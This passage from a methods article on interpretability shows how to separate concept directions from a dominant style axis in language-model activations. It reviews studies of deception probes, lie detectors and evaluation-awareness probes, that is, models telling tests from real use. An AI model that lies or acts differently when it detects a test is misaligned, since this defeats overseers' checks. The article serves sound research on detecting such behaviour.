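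The regression can cancel any multiple of $a$ in the candidate's score, so its predictions are the same however the investigator removes the dominant component, and even if they enter the raw score. The choice of removal method does affect how accurately the remainder predicts the concept on its own.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), a study of syntax probes, similarly compares regressions with one and two predictors, using a likelihood-ratio test. The standard form of this test uses the same data for fitting and testing and treats every example as independent. Testing on held-out prompt families avoids both problems. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) controls more strictly for differences between prompts when testing a direction that predicts whether a model's attempt at a problem will succeed. It keeps all attempts at one problem in the same fold and centres the activations within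 each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't inflate the direction's score. However, the published score is biased upwards because it comes from the best layer, which was chosen on the same data.

The relation between the axis score and the label may not be linear. If the concept is common at both ends of the axis and rare in the middle, $p_1$ does not capture this, and a remainder that only separates the ends from the middle seems to add information. Sorting the axis scores into ten bins and giving each bin its own constant in both regressions largely solves the problem.

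An axis score that measures style imperfectly is harder to deal with. Suppose the classes differ in style by one standard deviation, and $a$ is style plus noise of the same variance. Let $r$ be a second such measurement of style, with independent noise and no other connection to the concept. Adding $r$ raises the accuracy from 64% to 66%, because two noisy measurements give a better estimate of style than one. A small gain on unbalanced data is therefore weak evidence.

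### Leaks, new directions and shuffled labels

Take 100 activations of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with variance 1 in every coordinate, and label half of them at random. The averages of the two groups will be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4{,}096}{50}} \approx 12.8$$

apart. Scores along the line between the averages separate these 100 texts perfectly, but on new texts the same direction is right half the time. The texts used to extract the candidate, fit the regressions and measure the gain must therefore be separate, as in the three-way split that Naowarat and colleagues used.

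The removal must also be fitted on the extraction texts. LEACE's guarantee, for example, covers only the data used to fit the eraser, so fitting the eraser on the test texts would make the removal look more complete than it is.

Another mistake is to remove the dominant component from every activation and train a new probe on all that is left. The new probe searches thousands of dimensions for the best direction, so its accuracy shows whether the rest of the activation contains the concept but doesn't test the candidate. If the candidate in the constructed example were $10u$ plus noise, a new probe would still find $w$ and reach 97.7% accuracy. To test the candidate, the regression should use only two numbers per text, $a$ and $r$.

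Sometimes the question is about the whole activation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe for this case that has 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it would fit its training data perfectly with or without a signal. To guard against this, the paper uses cross-validation, sets the probe's penalty by nested cross-validation, and repeats the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

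For the nested comparison, an ordinary shuffle breaks the label's links to both style and the remainder. It is better to shuffle labels only among texts with similar axis scores, keeping prompt families together where possible. The positive texts then remain more formal, as in the real data, and only the remainder's additional information about the label is removed. Rerunning the extraction on each shuffle shows how large a gain the procedure produces without that information.

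Random directions are a useful second control. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both controls and reports the result against each in units of that control's spread, because the two differ more in spread than in mean. Other nuisance scores can also serve as baselines. For video models, *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) requires a probe to predict better than elapsed time does, and the equivalent baseline for text would be response length.

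### Matching, crossing and reversing

The investigator can also change the data instead of correcting for style in a regression, for example by matching the classes on the axis score. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this with prompt length, dividing one class into 30 length bins and drawing the same number of prompts per bin from the other. The same procedure works with axis scores, and in the constructed example it keeps about 62% of the texts. If the classes were three standard deviations apart in style, it would keep 13%, and these would be the least typical members of each class. As in the regression, the axis score measures style imperfectly, so texts with equal scores may still differ in style.

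A crossed data set contains texts in two styles, with and without the concept, in equal numbers for all four combinations. A reversed data set flips the usual association, so the positive texts are one standard deviation less formal than the negative ones. The table gives each score's accuracy in the constructed example, using directions, weights and cut-offs from the original data.

| Data | Style score | Raw candidate | Remainder | Style and remainder |
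|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 72% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Crossed | 50% | 53% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reversed | 31% | 34% | 97.7% | 96.6% |

The raw candidate's accuracy falls along with the style score's, even though the candidate contains the concept's full shift. If the concept had no effect along $w$, the remainder's accuracy would be 50% in every row, and the raw candidate would be no more accurate than the style score.

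### Evaluation awareness in a crossed design

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually look for it by training a probe on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova added ordinary requests in a test format and tests in a casual format. For the first, a language model rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The second were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark for dialogue reasoning. The probes read the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts they classified as evaluation at layer 24.

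| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat requests | Rewritten chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark layout rather than a formal tone. When chat requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone without that layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

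The second row is weaker evidence of evaluation awareness. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, and the first line of a dialogue hardly looks like a test, so the probe may have learned only to recognise MuTual. Using a new source for each combination would show whether it had.

Rewriting can also introduce artefacts. The rewriting model had filled in answers to some of the multiple-choice questions. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of them as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, length and style, but with so few pairs, sampling noise becomes the greater concern.

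### Deception in eight styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on honest and deceptive answers in each of eight styles, including pirate, poetic and robotic. The probes came from Gemma 3 models that had answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.993 on ordinary answers but averaged 0.485 across the eight styles.

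Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four, where it scored 0.983, up from the earlier 0.485. The new probe also read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe at layer 34 without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. Most of the improvement therefore came with the change of layer, and the extra training data added 0.06, although Kumar attributes the earlier low score to narrow training data. Performance on ordinary answers was nearly perfect at both layers, so the problem at layer 27 didn't show up there.

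A crossed design separates only the factors it crosses, and this one crossed style with the instruction to lie, not with lying itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" cases, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probe for the largest model detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for real lies. The probe probably responds to the instruction, as Kumar acknowledges.

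Kumar also compared probes on nested sets of principal components. A probe that used only PC1 of the training activations had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model. With the first five components the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99, and with fifty it was at least 0.994. This shows that PC1 isn't the direction the fifty-component probe found. Kumar concludes from the comparison, together with poor transfer between data sets, that no single direction represents deception. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because a logistic regression on fifty components also produces a single direction.

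### Reversing the usual association

In most training data for lie detectors, the true answer is also the likely answer, the answer the speaker believes and the answer that follows the instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) reversed these associations one at a time. To make false answers likely, they showed the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded errors. To reverse the association with belief, they gave the model a character who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13. To make the wrong answer the compliant one, they asked for answers in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets.

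They also had models play 15 characters who deny facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and paired each false answer with a true one from the default assistant. Because the system prompt alone reveals the label, they made a second version that places both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives the AUROC for truth in Llama 3.3 70B for probes trained on different material.

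| Training material | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
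| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five probes would have looked usable from the first column alone. An AUROC far below 0.5 on reversed data is more informative than one near 0.5, because it shows that the score tracks whatever the investigator reversed, or something closely tied to it.

The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so its perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompts is better evidence, since its training data include no such prompts.

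The compliance test may measure something narrower than compliance. A true answer after a flat-earther's prompt also disobeys the prompt, yet the probe in the fourth row scored 0.901 there and 0.032 in the bracket test. Perhaps the brackets affect the score. A probe can also pass all the reversals and still fail another test. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed sets but scored 0.171 with the character prompts, so it must depend on something else that nobody has identified.

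A model may have a general representation of a concept even if probes for it fail to transfer between datasets. For one dataset in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted a true statement as the lie because it went against what the user expected. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on this set, and a probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. But a probe trained on all the sets did well on every one, so there is a direction that works across them, which the single-set probes had missed.

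The result also shows how much a reversal depends on the definition of a lie. von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, whatever character is speaking, so the flat-earther lies by calling the Earth flat. Ying and colleagues used a definition under which a dishonest character lies by telling the truth. A candidate direction can't pass both tests with the same sign, so the investigator has to choose the definition before looking at the results.

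### Lies and honest answers with the same words

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) held the wording fixed by comparing lies and honest answers that used identical sentences. It used a data set in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, sometimes truthfully. In Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of the lies and 112 of the honest answers were exactly "I do not know the answer."

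Each persona direction tested was the average activation for deceptive roles minus that for honest ones. At a fixed threshold, the direction built from roles that deny knowledge flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but these were too rare to lower its score on the whole data set much. On lies and honest denials with identical wording, the three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.715, 0.712 and 0.721, all below the 97.5th percentile for random directions (0.733). Random directions presumably scored this high because the lies and honest denials answered different questions, which would affect many directions at once.

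Al Zami and colleagues then built another direction from questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the identical sentences. Removing its component along a direction for the wording of denials changed that score only to 0.792, but lowered the score on the whole data set from 0.865 to 0.349. The remainder was therefore about as predictive as the full direction where the wording was identical, and most of the full direction's apparent success elsewhere came from differences in wording.

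The results vary between models. In Mistral Small 3.1, one persona direction beat the random directions, 0.784 to 0.755. In Gemma 3 27B, the knowledge direction did not beat them, although that test had only 34 lies. The questions can also still differ in topic when the reply is fixed, so even the 0.793 could partly reflect what people ask about.

### Confound or constituent

In the constructed example, the classes differ by $10u + 4w$. Either the concept shifts activations by $4w$ and the positive texts happen to be more formal, or the concept itself shifts activations by $10u + 4w$. No analysis of the original data can distinguish these cases, because both produce the same averages, the same covariance, the same accuracy for every score, and the same gain in the nested comparison. The remainder is the concept direction in the first case but only a minor part of it in the second.

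Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) face this ambiguity in *ICON decomposition*, where they try to measure how much of a layer's variance each of several concepts explains in medical image classifiers. Correlated concepts share some of the variance, and no calculation can divide that part uniquely. In the unbalanced constructed data, for example, the total variance along $u$ is 125. The difference between the classes contributes 25, so the concept label alone explains 20%. A perfect formality rating alone explains 100%, so adding the label explains nothing more. The concept's contribution is therefore 20% if the label enters the calculation first and zero if the formality rating does.

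By convention, ICON credits a dominant concept with everything it shares with weaker ones. It finds combinations of concepts that covary strongly with the layer, ranks the concepts in each combination by weight, and credits each concept only with what the higher-ranked ones leave unexplained. In the example, ICON would credit formality with all 100%.

This works well for finding shortcuts, where false alarms are the main problem. Rane and colleagues tested a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a certain artefact in training. As they made the artefact more common among the melanomas in the test images, its normalised importance rose to 12% under a linear probe but stayed below 1% under ICON. ICON's results also suggested that a model predicting binge drinking from brain scans relied mainly on sex. When they retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its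 accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%. The retraining is stronger evidence than the decomposition because it changed the association between sex and drinking instead of dividing up the effects of that association. When a concept overlaps with a dominant axis, ICON's convention assigns the overlap to the axis in advance, even though whether it belongs there is the question being tested.

To resolve the dispute, the investigator needs texts in which style and concept vary independently, and a measure of style other than the axis score, because matching on the axis score removes the difference along $u$ whether it comes from style or from the concept. Suppose human readers confirm that the texts with and without the concept are equally formal. If the average difference along $u$ is now zero, the original $10u$ was a confound. If it's still 10, it belongs to the concept, and a difference of 6 would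 suggest a mixture.

The evidence is divided on whether the dominant persona component is part of the concept of deception. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) computed principal components from deceptive and honest roles in two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. PC1 separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones. For most pairs of data sets, probes that used only the first three component scores transferred to new data better than probes on the full activations. Removing PC1 from a deception direction might therefore remove the part that generalises best.

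In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, Al Zami and colleagues found that this kind of probe did worse on other data sets than probes on the full activations, with an average AUROC of 0.639 compared with 0.732. A single contrast between larger groups of roles did much better, at 0.916. But when they left out the data set about hazardous knowledge, the best direction was one for sycophancy, which was built without any deceptive roles and scored 0.936. The directions that transfer may therefore capture a broad difference between personas that usually accompanies lying.

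The decisive experiment isn't possible for some concepts because they can't be varied independently of the dominant axis. A text can hardly sound professional in a thoroughly casual style, and a model can't drop its assistant persona while sounding exactly as it does by default. One cell of the crossed design is then empty or contains only odd examples, and results from those may not apply to ordinary text. The investigator can still report how much the remainder adds to the prediction, but can't determine whether the part along the dominant axis belongs to the concept.

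## Testing separate causal effects by steering and ablation

A remainder can predict a concept without influencing the model's behaviour, because a model may compute something it never uses. To test for influence, the investigator changes the activations along the remainder and measures how the generated text changes.

### Steering with each part

The investigator splits the candidate into its part along PC1 and the remainder, steers with the whole candidate and with each part, and compares the results with those of random vectors. The results depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. In the constructed example, the candidate is $10u + 4w$, with style along $u$ and the concept along $w$. The table shows what each vector adds to an activation at its original length and when scaled to a length of 4.

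| Vector | Original length | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole candidate | $10u + 4w$ | $3.7u + 1.5w$ |
| Part along PC1 | $10u$ | $4u$ |
| Remainder | $4w$ | $4w$ |

Runs at the original lengths show how much of the candidate's effect comes from each part. But a short remainder may be too weak to change the text visibly even if its direction matters, so the investigator also needs the equal-length runs. Those can exaggerate the remainder's effect relative to the whole candidate's. At length 4, the remainder moves activations 4 units along the concept and the whole candidate moves them only 1.5, even though both produce the same shift along the concept at their original lengths.

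Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, tie the common length to the size of the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,L\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

$L$ is the average length of the activations in the negative examples, and $c$ is the chosen strength. In a model with massive activations, a few tokens can inflate this average, so the median is safer.

The full procedure is as follows. The investigator

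1. fixes the layer, the token positions and a set of held-out prompts that don't mention the concept;
2. generates responses without steering, then with the whole candidate, each part and at least 50 random vectors, at five or more strengths and with both signs;
3. has a judge who doesn't know the condition score the target concept, several other concepts, style and coherence, each separately;
4. plots every score against strength and sets aside the strengths at which coherence collapses;
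5. expresses each change in units of the spread that random vectors produce.

For outcome $k$ and remainder $r$, the last step gives

$$Z_k(r) = \frac{\Delta_k(r) - \operatorname{mean}\,\Delta_k(\text{random})}{\operatorname{sd}\,\Delta_k(\text{random})}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change from the unsteered model. Ten points of honesty and ten points of formality aren't comparable on a judge's scale, but these values are. The remainder has a separate effect if it moves the target in the intended direction and $|Z_{\text{target}}|$ exceeds $|Z_{\text{style}}|$ by more than resampling the prompts would explain. It also helps to compare the whole candidate and the remainder at strengths that raise the target equally. If the remainder changes style less at that point, removing PC1 made the steering more specific.

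The parts' effects may not sum to the effect of the whole candidate. If the whole candidate raises honesty by 30 points and its parts separately raise it by 5 and 8, the other 17 points depend on the combination and can't be attributed to either part alone.

Random vectors are a necessary control because almost any large push to the activations changes the text somehow. *Many Are My Names* steered Gemma 3 4B with 50 random directions at each of three layers, and a judge found a consistent change in the responses for 36, 30 and 20 of them. Most of these changes had no clear theme, and none made the characters in the text behave more like an AI assistant, as some of the study's selected directions did. A consistent change is therefore weak evidence, and the kind of change matters much more. When testing the remainder, the random vectors should also be perpendicular to PC1, and some should come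 from shuffled labels, since Eftekharizadeh found that shuffled-label directions could reproduce most of an effect.

### Style controls for an analogy direction

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) applies several of these controls to a direction for explaining things by analogy. The direction is the average activation for prompts that request an analogy minus the average for prompts that request a technical explanation. Xu added this direction to the activations of seven chat models as they answered 300 neutral prompts, and a judge model rated analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following from 1 to 5. The table gives the changes from the unsteered model at each model's best steering strength.

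| Model | Analogy quality | Fluency | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.42 | +0.52 | +0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.79 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.85 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.24 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.36 | +0.33 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.80 | +0.64 | +0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.36 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Xu concludes that the direction is specific to analogies. Results from the larger Gemma models support this, but steering raised fluency more than analogy quality in the smallest Gemma model, and raised the two almost equally in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. A single combined score would have hidden this difference between the models. Fluency scores may have risen because the judge rates a response with a vivid analogy higher on everything. Human raters confirmed that the analogies were real, giving steered responses an average analogy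 rating of 3.16, compared with 1.32 for unsteered ones.

Three further controls used Gemma 2 9B. Random vectors of the same length left the combined score at about 3.22, compared with 3.94 for the analogy direction. Subtracting the direction on prompts that invite analogies lowered analogy quality from 3.22 to 2.41. Merely disrupting the model wouldn't raise the score when the direction is added and lower it when the direction is subtracted. Xu also steered on creative-writing prompts to test whether the direction just makes text simpler. The responses grew from 49 to 57 tokens, contained more analogies and stayed fluent. Simplification is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the direction could still carry some other feature of style, such as a chattier tone.

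A small part of a vector can also cause a large side effect. At strengths above 2, the raw analogy direction made the models' output collapse, which Xu traced to a component along the output direction for the word "Imagine". Projecting out this component shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%, though a 5% loss of length means that about 10% of the squared length lay along that word. The cleaned direction still had a narrow working range in Gemma 2, where the combined score peaked at a strength of 1 and collapsed from 1.5 upwards. In Qwen 2.5, the score was still rising at 2. Testing only at a strength of 1.5 would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the two model families.

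The shape of the curve can also differ between outcomes. For example, steering along the Assistant Axis changed Qwen's stated identity before it changed Qwen's prose.

### Purity across prompts

Judges can score only the concepts someone thought to list. Hiramatsu and colleagues measure how consistent a steering vector's effect is without naming the effect in advance. They steer a model on 128 general instructions, and for each one a judge names the most prominent concept that steering introduced. They turn these names into text embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and average the cosine between pairs, so a steering vector that always adds the same concept scores high. For their other measure, which needs no judge, they embed the responses, subtract the unsteered response's embedding from the steered one's for each instruction, and average the cosines between these differences.

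They used the measures to compare the plain difference in means with vectors from a small sparse autoencoder trained on differences between matched activations. For a contrast between biomedical and general text, the difference in means scored 0.14 to 0.21 on the consistency of named concepts, depending on model and layer. The concepts it affected ranged from immune signalling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. The autoencoder's vectors averaged 0.33 to 0.46, and individual vectors represented narrower topics such as medical treatment or cell signalling.

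Part of this gain comes from selection. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only vectors whose effects matched a judge's description of them, which already favours consistent vectors. When they applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences, in most settings it produced only part of the gain.

A vector can have high purity without having the intended effect. For a contrast between unsafe and safe responses, the difference-in-means vector from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B had a purity of 0.504, above the autoencoder vectors' average of 0.438. Its purity was high because it mostly introduced cyberattacks, a much narrower subject than unsafe behaviour. A vector that added the same refusal to every response would also have very high purity.

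The embedding shifts can also be compared between vectors, which makes them useful for the split candidate. If the remainder's shifts resemble one another much more than they resemble those of the part along PC1, the two parts have distinguishable effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim that their own vectors have distinguishable effects, and stress that this claim is about behaviour, since the vectors needn't be perpendicular. The judge's scores are still necessary because an embedding may hardly change when honesty does if the topic and wording stay the same.

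### Side effects between correlated traits

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effect of steering with one of two trait vectors that had a cosine of 0.601. The two vectors, for nervous and careless, were among ten extracted for personality traits, two for each of psychology's "Big Five" dimensions. A judge model rated both traits from 0 to 100 during steering with the nervous vector alone.

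| Strength | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

Increasing the nervous vector's steering strength from 0 to 2 raised the nervous score by 83.8 points and the careless score by 15.4, or 18% as much. The cosine between the nervous and careless vectors alone would suggest a much larger rise in the careless score. If the two vectors are about equally long, the nervous vector at strength 2 has a component along the careless vector that is 1.2 times the careless vector's length. Steering with the careless vector itself at strength 1 raised the careless score from 2.8 to 83.8. So either the component the vectors share has little to do with carelessness itself, or the rest of the nervous vector counteracts its effect.

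The 18% figure depends on the strength and the scale. At strength 1, the side effect is 24% of the main effect. Ratings near 0 or 100 also can't move much further toward the ends of the scale. Converting the ratings to log-odds, which stretches those ends, raises the figure at strength 2 from 18% to 38%, though the main effect is still more than twice as large as the side effect.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether side effects add together. Steering with the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and steering with the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Steering with both gave a carelessness score of 11.2, exactly the baseline of 2.8 plus the two increases. In another experiment, they held the outgoing vector constant and varied the strength of the compassionate vector. Each unit of strength changed agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6.

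They attribute the correlations between traits to stereotypes in the training text, but a dominant axis could also explain them. The calm and dependable vectors have a cosine of 0.751, and both traits score above 93 without steering, as one would expect of a default assistant. Calm and careless have a cosine of −0.714. Removing PC1 of the ten vectors from each vector and repeating the nervous test would show whether the shared component causes the side effect.

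Whether a vector appears to affect only its own concept depends heavily on which other concepts are scored. The inventive vector barely changed the nervous and careless ratings, but it raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with from 25.3% to 29.8%. An evaluation of personality alone would have missed this modest increase.

### Passive and active movement along an axis

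Investigators can also read the dominant axis inside the model while they steer. Suppose they add a vector of length $\alpha$ along the unit vector $w$, and the axis is the unit vector $g$. The score on $g$ immediately changes by

$$\alpha\,(w \cdot g)$$

and this change tends to persist in later layers. It requires no response from the model at all. A candidate with a cosine of 0.93 with PC1 will always move the PC1 score, so that movement isn't evidence that the concept causes a change in style.

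*Many Are My Names* separates this passive movement from what later layers add. The axis in this case runs from the default assistant to role-played characters. The study steers with a feature of a sparse autoencoder, once with each sign, and records the distance between the two resulting scores on the axis at every later layer. Later layers transform the added vector, so the cosine formula can't give the passive movement exactly. The study estimates it by steering with 40 randomly chosen features and fitting a straight line, at each layer, that predicts the movement from the feature's cosine with the axis. The active part is whatever exceeds the line:

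$$z = \frac{\text{measured movement} - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 \cos)}{\text{spread of the random features around the line}}$$

If the line predicts a movement of 3, the random features scatter around it by 1, and the tested feature produces a movement of 6, then the excess is 6 − 3 = 3, so half of the tested feature's movement is active and $z$ is 3.

The study applied this to 11 features that make text more literary when added and more like the assistant when subtracted. At the layer where each feature's effect peaked, $z$ ranged from 1.0 to 3.7. The upper values are good evidence of active movement, but 1.0 is not, because roughly one random feature in six would exceed it by chance at any given layer, and choosing the best of many layers raises that chance. The study also reports p-values below one in a million for most layers, but these come from a test of whether a feature's movement is consistent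 across 40 prompts, which many random features would probably pass too.

When a candidate direction is split into a PC1 component and a remainder, the remainder is perpendicular to PC1, so steering with it doesn't immediately change the PC1 score. If the score still changes in later layers by more than it does for random perpendicular vectors, the model is turning the concept into a change of style, which removing the overlap from the vector can't prevent.

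### When removing a component weakens steering

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much of its effect a steering vector loses when they project out a component. The behaviours they steered towards included mentioning cats, using many emojis and refusing requests. Steering worked poorly with vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour, but well with vectors taken from the last token before such an answer. Vectors averaged over both the prompt and the answer also worked well, and Ye and colleagues suspected this was because they contained the signal from just before the answer.

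To test this, they took the activations just before the behaviour and computed, for each model and target, the first principal component of the differences between positive and negative examples. They projected this direction out of the averaged vectors and steered again. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the target behaviour and were still readable.

| Model | Prompt and answer, before | After | Answer only, before | After |
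|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.1 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 14.9 | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.7 | 33.4 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

The removed component clearly mattered, but the remainders of the prompt-and-answer vectors kept 59% to 65% of the original success rate, so the concept did not lie only in the removed part. The removed direction was specific to the target, and vectors of its type were the most effective in the study overall. Projecting one out therefore deletes part of the concept along with anything general about starting an answer.

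The comparison has no random-direction control, but that would be too easy a baseline because removing a random direction hardly changes a vector. A better control would remove the emoji direction from the cat vector. If success fell just as far, the two targets would share a general component. The success rate also combines the target with readability, so a lower rate for the remainder could mean fewer cats or more broken text.

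Another experiment by Ye and colleagues had the opposite result. They took activations from prompts that set up the target behaviour and stopped just before it, then subtracted activations from prompts with the same final question and the same beginning of an answer but no set-up. This removes what the two prompts have in common. In Gemma, the success rate of averaged vectors rose from 28.8% to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% when subtracting ordinary negative examples. Llama and Qwen also improved. Removing a shared component can therefore strengthen or weaken steering, depending on whether that component contains the target. The change in success rate alone isn't enough to determine what the remainder contains.

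### Ablation

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the unsteered model depends on that direction. The investigator can ablate the part of the direction along PC1, the remainder, or both, and should measure the same outcomes as for steering. Replacing each score with its average for comparable tokens is safer than setting it to zero, because Delisle and Tan's results show how much damage an unusual value on PC1 can do.

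If ablating a direction has no effect on behaviour, that's weak evidence against the direction having a causal role. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names*, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to influence. The study explains that several features can carry the same information and that the model can recover it from other tokens. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies, but it may push activations into states that never occur naturally.

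Steering can also fail for a direction that matters. Xu extracted an analogy direction from the base versions of the same seven models. Steering with it had almost no effect at any layer in the Gemma 2 base models, but the Qwen 2.5 base models did respond. Xu infers that the direction exists in every base model and that exposure to instructions makes it usable. The cosines with the chat models' directions (0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen) are better evidence that the direction exists than the extraction itself. In such cases, it is worth measuring how much steering changes the next-token probabilities as well as the text.

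### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a successful steering experiment doesn't identify what a vector represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give an argument from linear algebra. For a small strength $\alpha$, the model's output scores for the next token change by approximately

$$\alpha J v$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and the two vectors steer identically. When $J$ has a rank below the number of dimensions, there are infinitely many such vectors.

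If moving activations along $u$ had no effect on the output, the candidate $10u + 4w$ and its remainder $4w$ would steer identically at their original lengths, even though their cosines with PC1 are 0.93 and 0. No behavioural test could then show which of them represents the concept.

Venkatesh and Kurapath partly acknowledge the limits of this argument. It holds only where the linear approximation is accurate. The matrix $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector that is inert for one prompt may not be inert for another. The equivalence would be exact over all prompts only if $v_0$ were inert for every prompt.

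Their experiments test approximate equivalence in a Llama and a Qwen model, for five traits such as formality and sentiment. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and compared the steered responses with and without it. The average difference, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the gap between two averages in standard deviations), was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. With 100 independent responses in each group, chance alone would give an average of about 0.11, so the added vector made hardly any difference, as one would expect of a random control. If the steering vector was 5 units long, the cosine between it and the sum was still 0.98.

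Two extraction methods, the difference in means and the first principal component, gave vectors with cosines between −0.54 and +0.32, yet the responses they produced differed by a $d$ of at most 0.25. However, each of these comparisons is between two steered models, and two vectors that had no effect would also produce equivalent responses. Im and Li found that steering with principal components often does very little. Showing that the vectors are equally effective therefore requires comparing both with the unsteered model.

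### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

A 2024 experiment began with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model with 2,048-dimensional activations, answer in program code when added at layer 8. An optimiser then searched for another vector, perpendicular to the original, that would produce the same activations at layer 16. It repeated the search many times, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code.

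One critic suggested that each vector might have a moderate component along a single true coding direction. Another showed that this can't be true of all 800 vectors, because the squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with any fixed direction add up to at most 1. No more than 11 of them can have a cosine of 0.3 or higher, and if all 800 had equal cosines, each would be at most 0.035.

The new vectors were also much longer than the original, at about 20 units compared with 7, and had no effect when scaled down to 7. This suggests they may push the model into states it wouldn't otherwise enter, though they worked on prompts the optimiser hadn't used. An average of 20 of them no longer produced code, but scaling it back up restored the effect. The failure had at first seemed to show that the vectors' effects don't combine, until a critic pointed out that the average of $n$ perpendicular vectors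 of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

The optimiser matched the activations at layer 16, so all these vectors led to nearly the same state there by design. The result shows that many different changes at layer 8 can have the same effect eight layers later, not that the model has 800 representations of code.

### What behavioural tests still establish

Different vectors can have the same effect on a model, which limits conclusions about representation more than conclusions about separate effects. If the remainder makes a model more honest and the part along PC1 makes it more formal, the two aren't interchangeable. Inert components can't explain the difference either. The investigator can then claim that the two directions have different effects for the layer, prompts and strengths tested. Likewise, if the remainder fails to change the target while random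 vectors of equal length succeed, it is a poor means of control.

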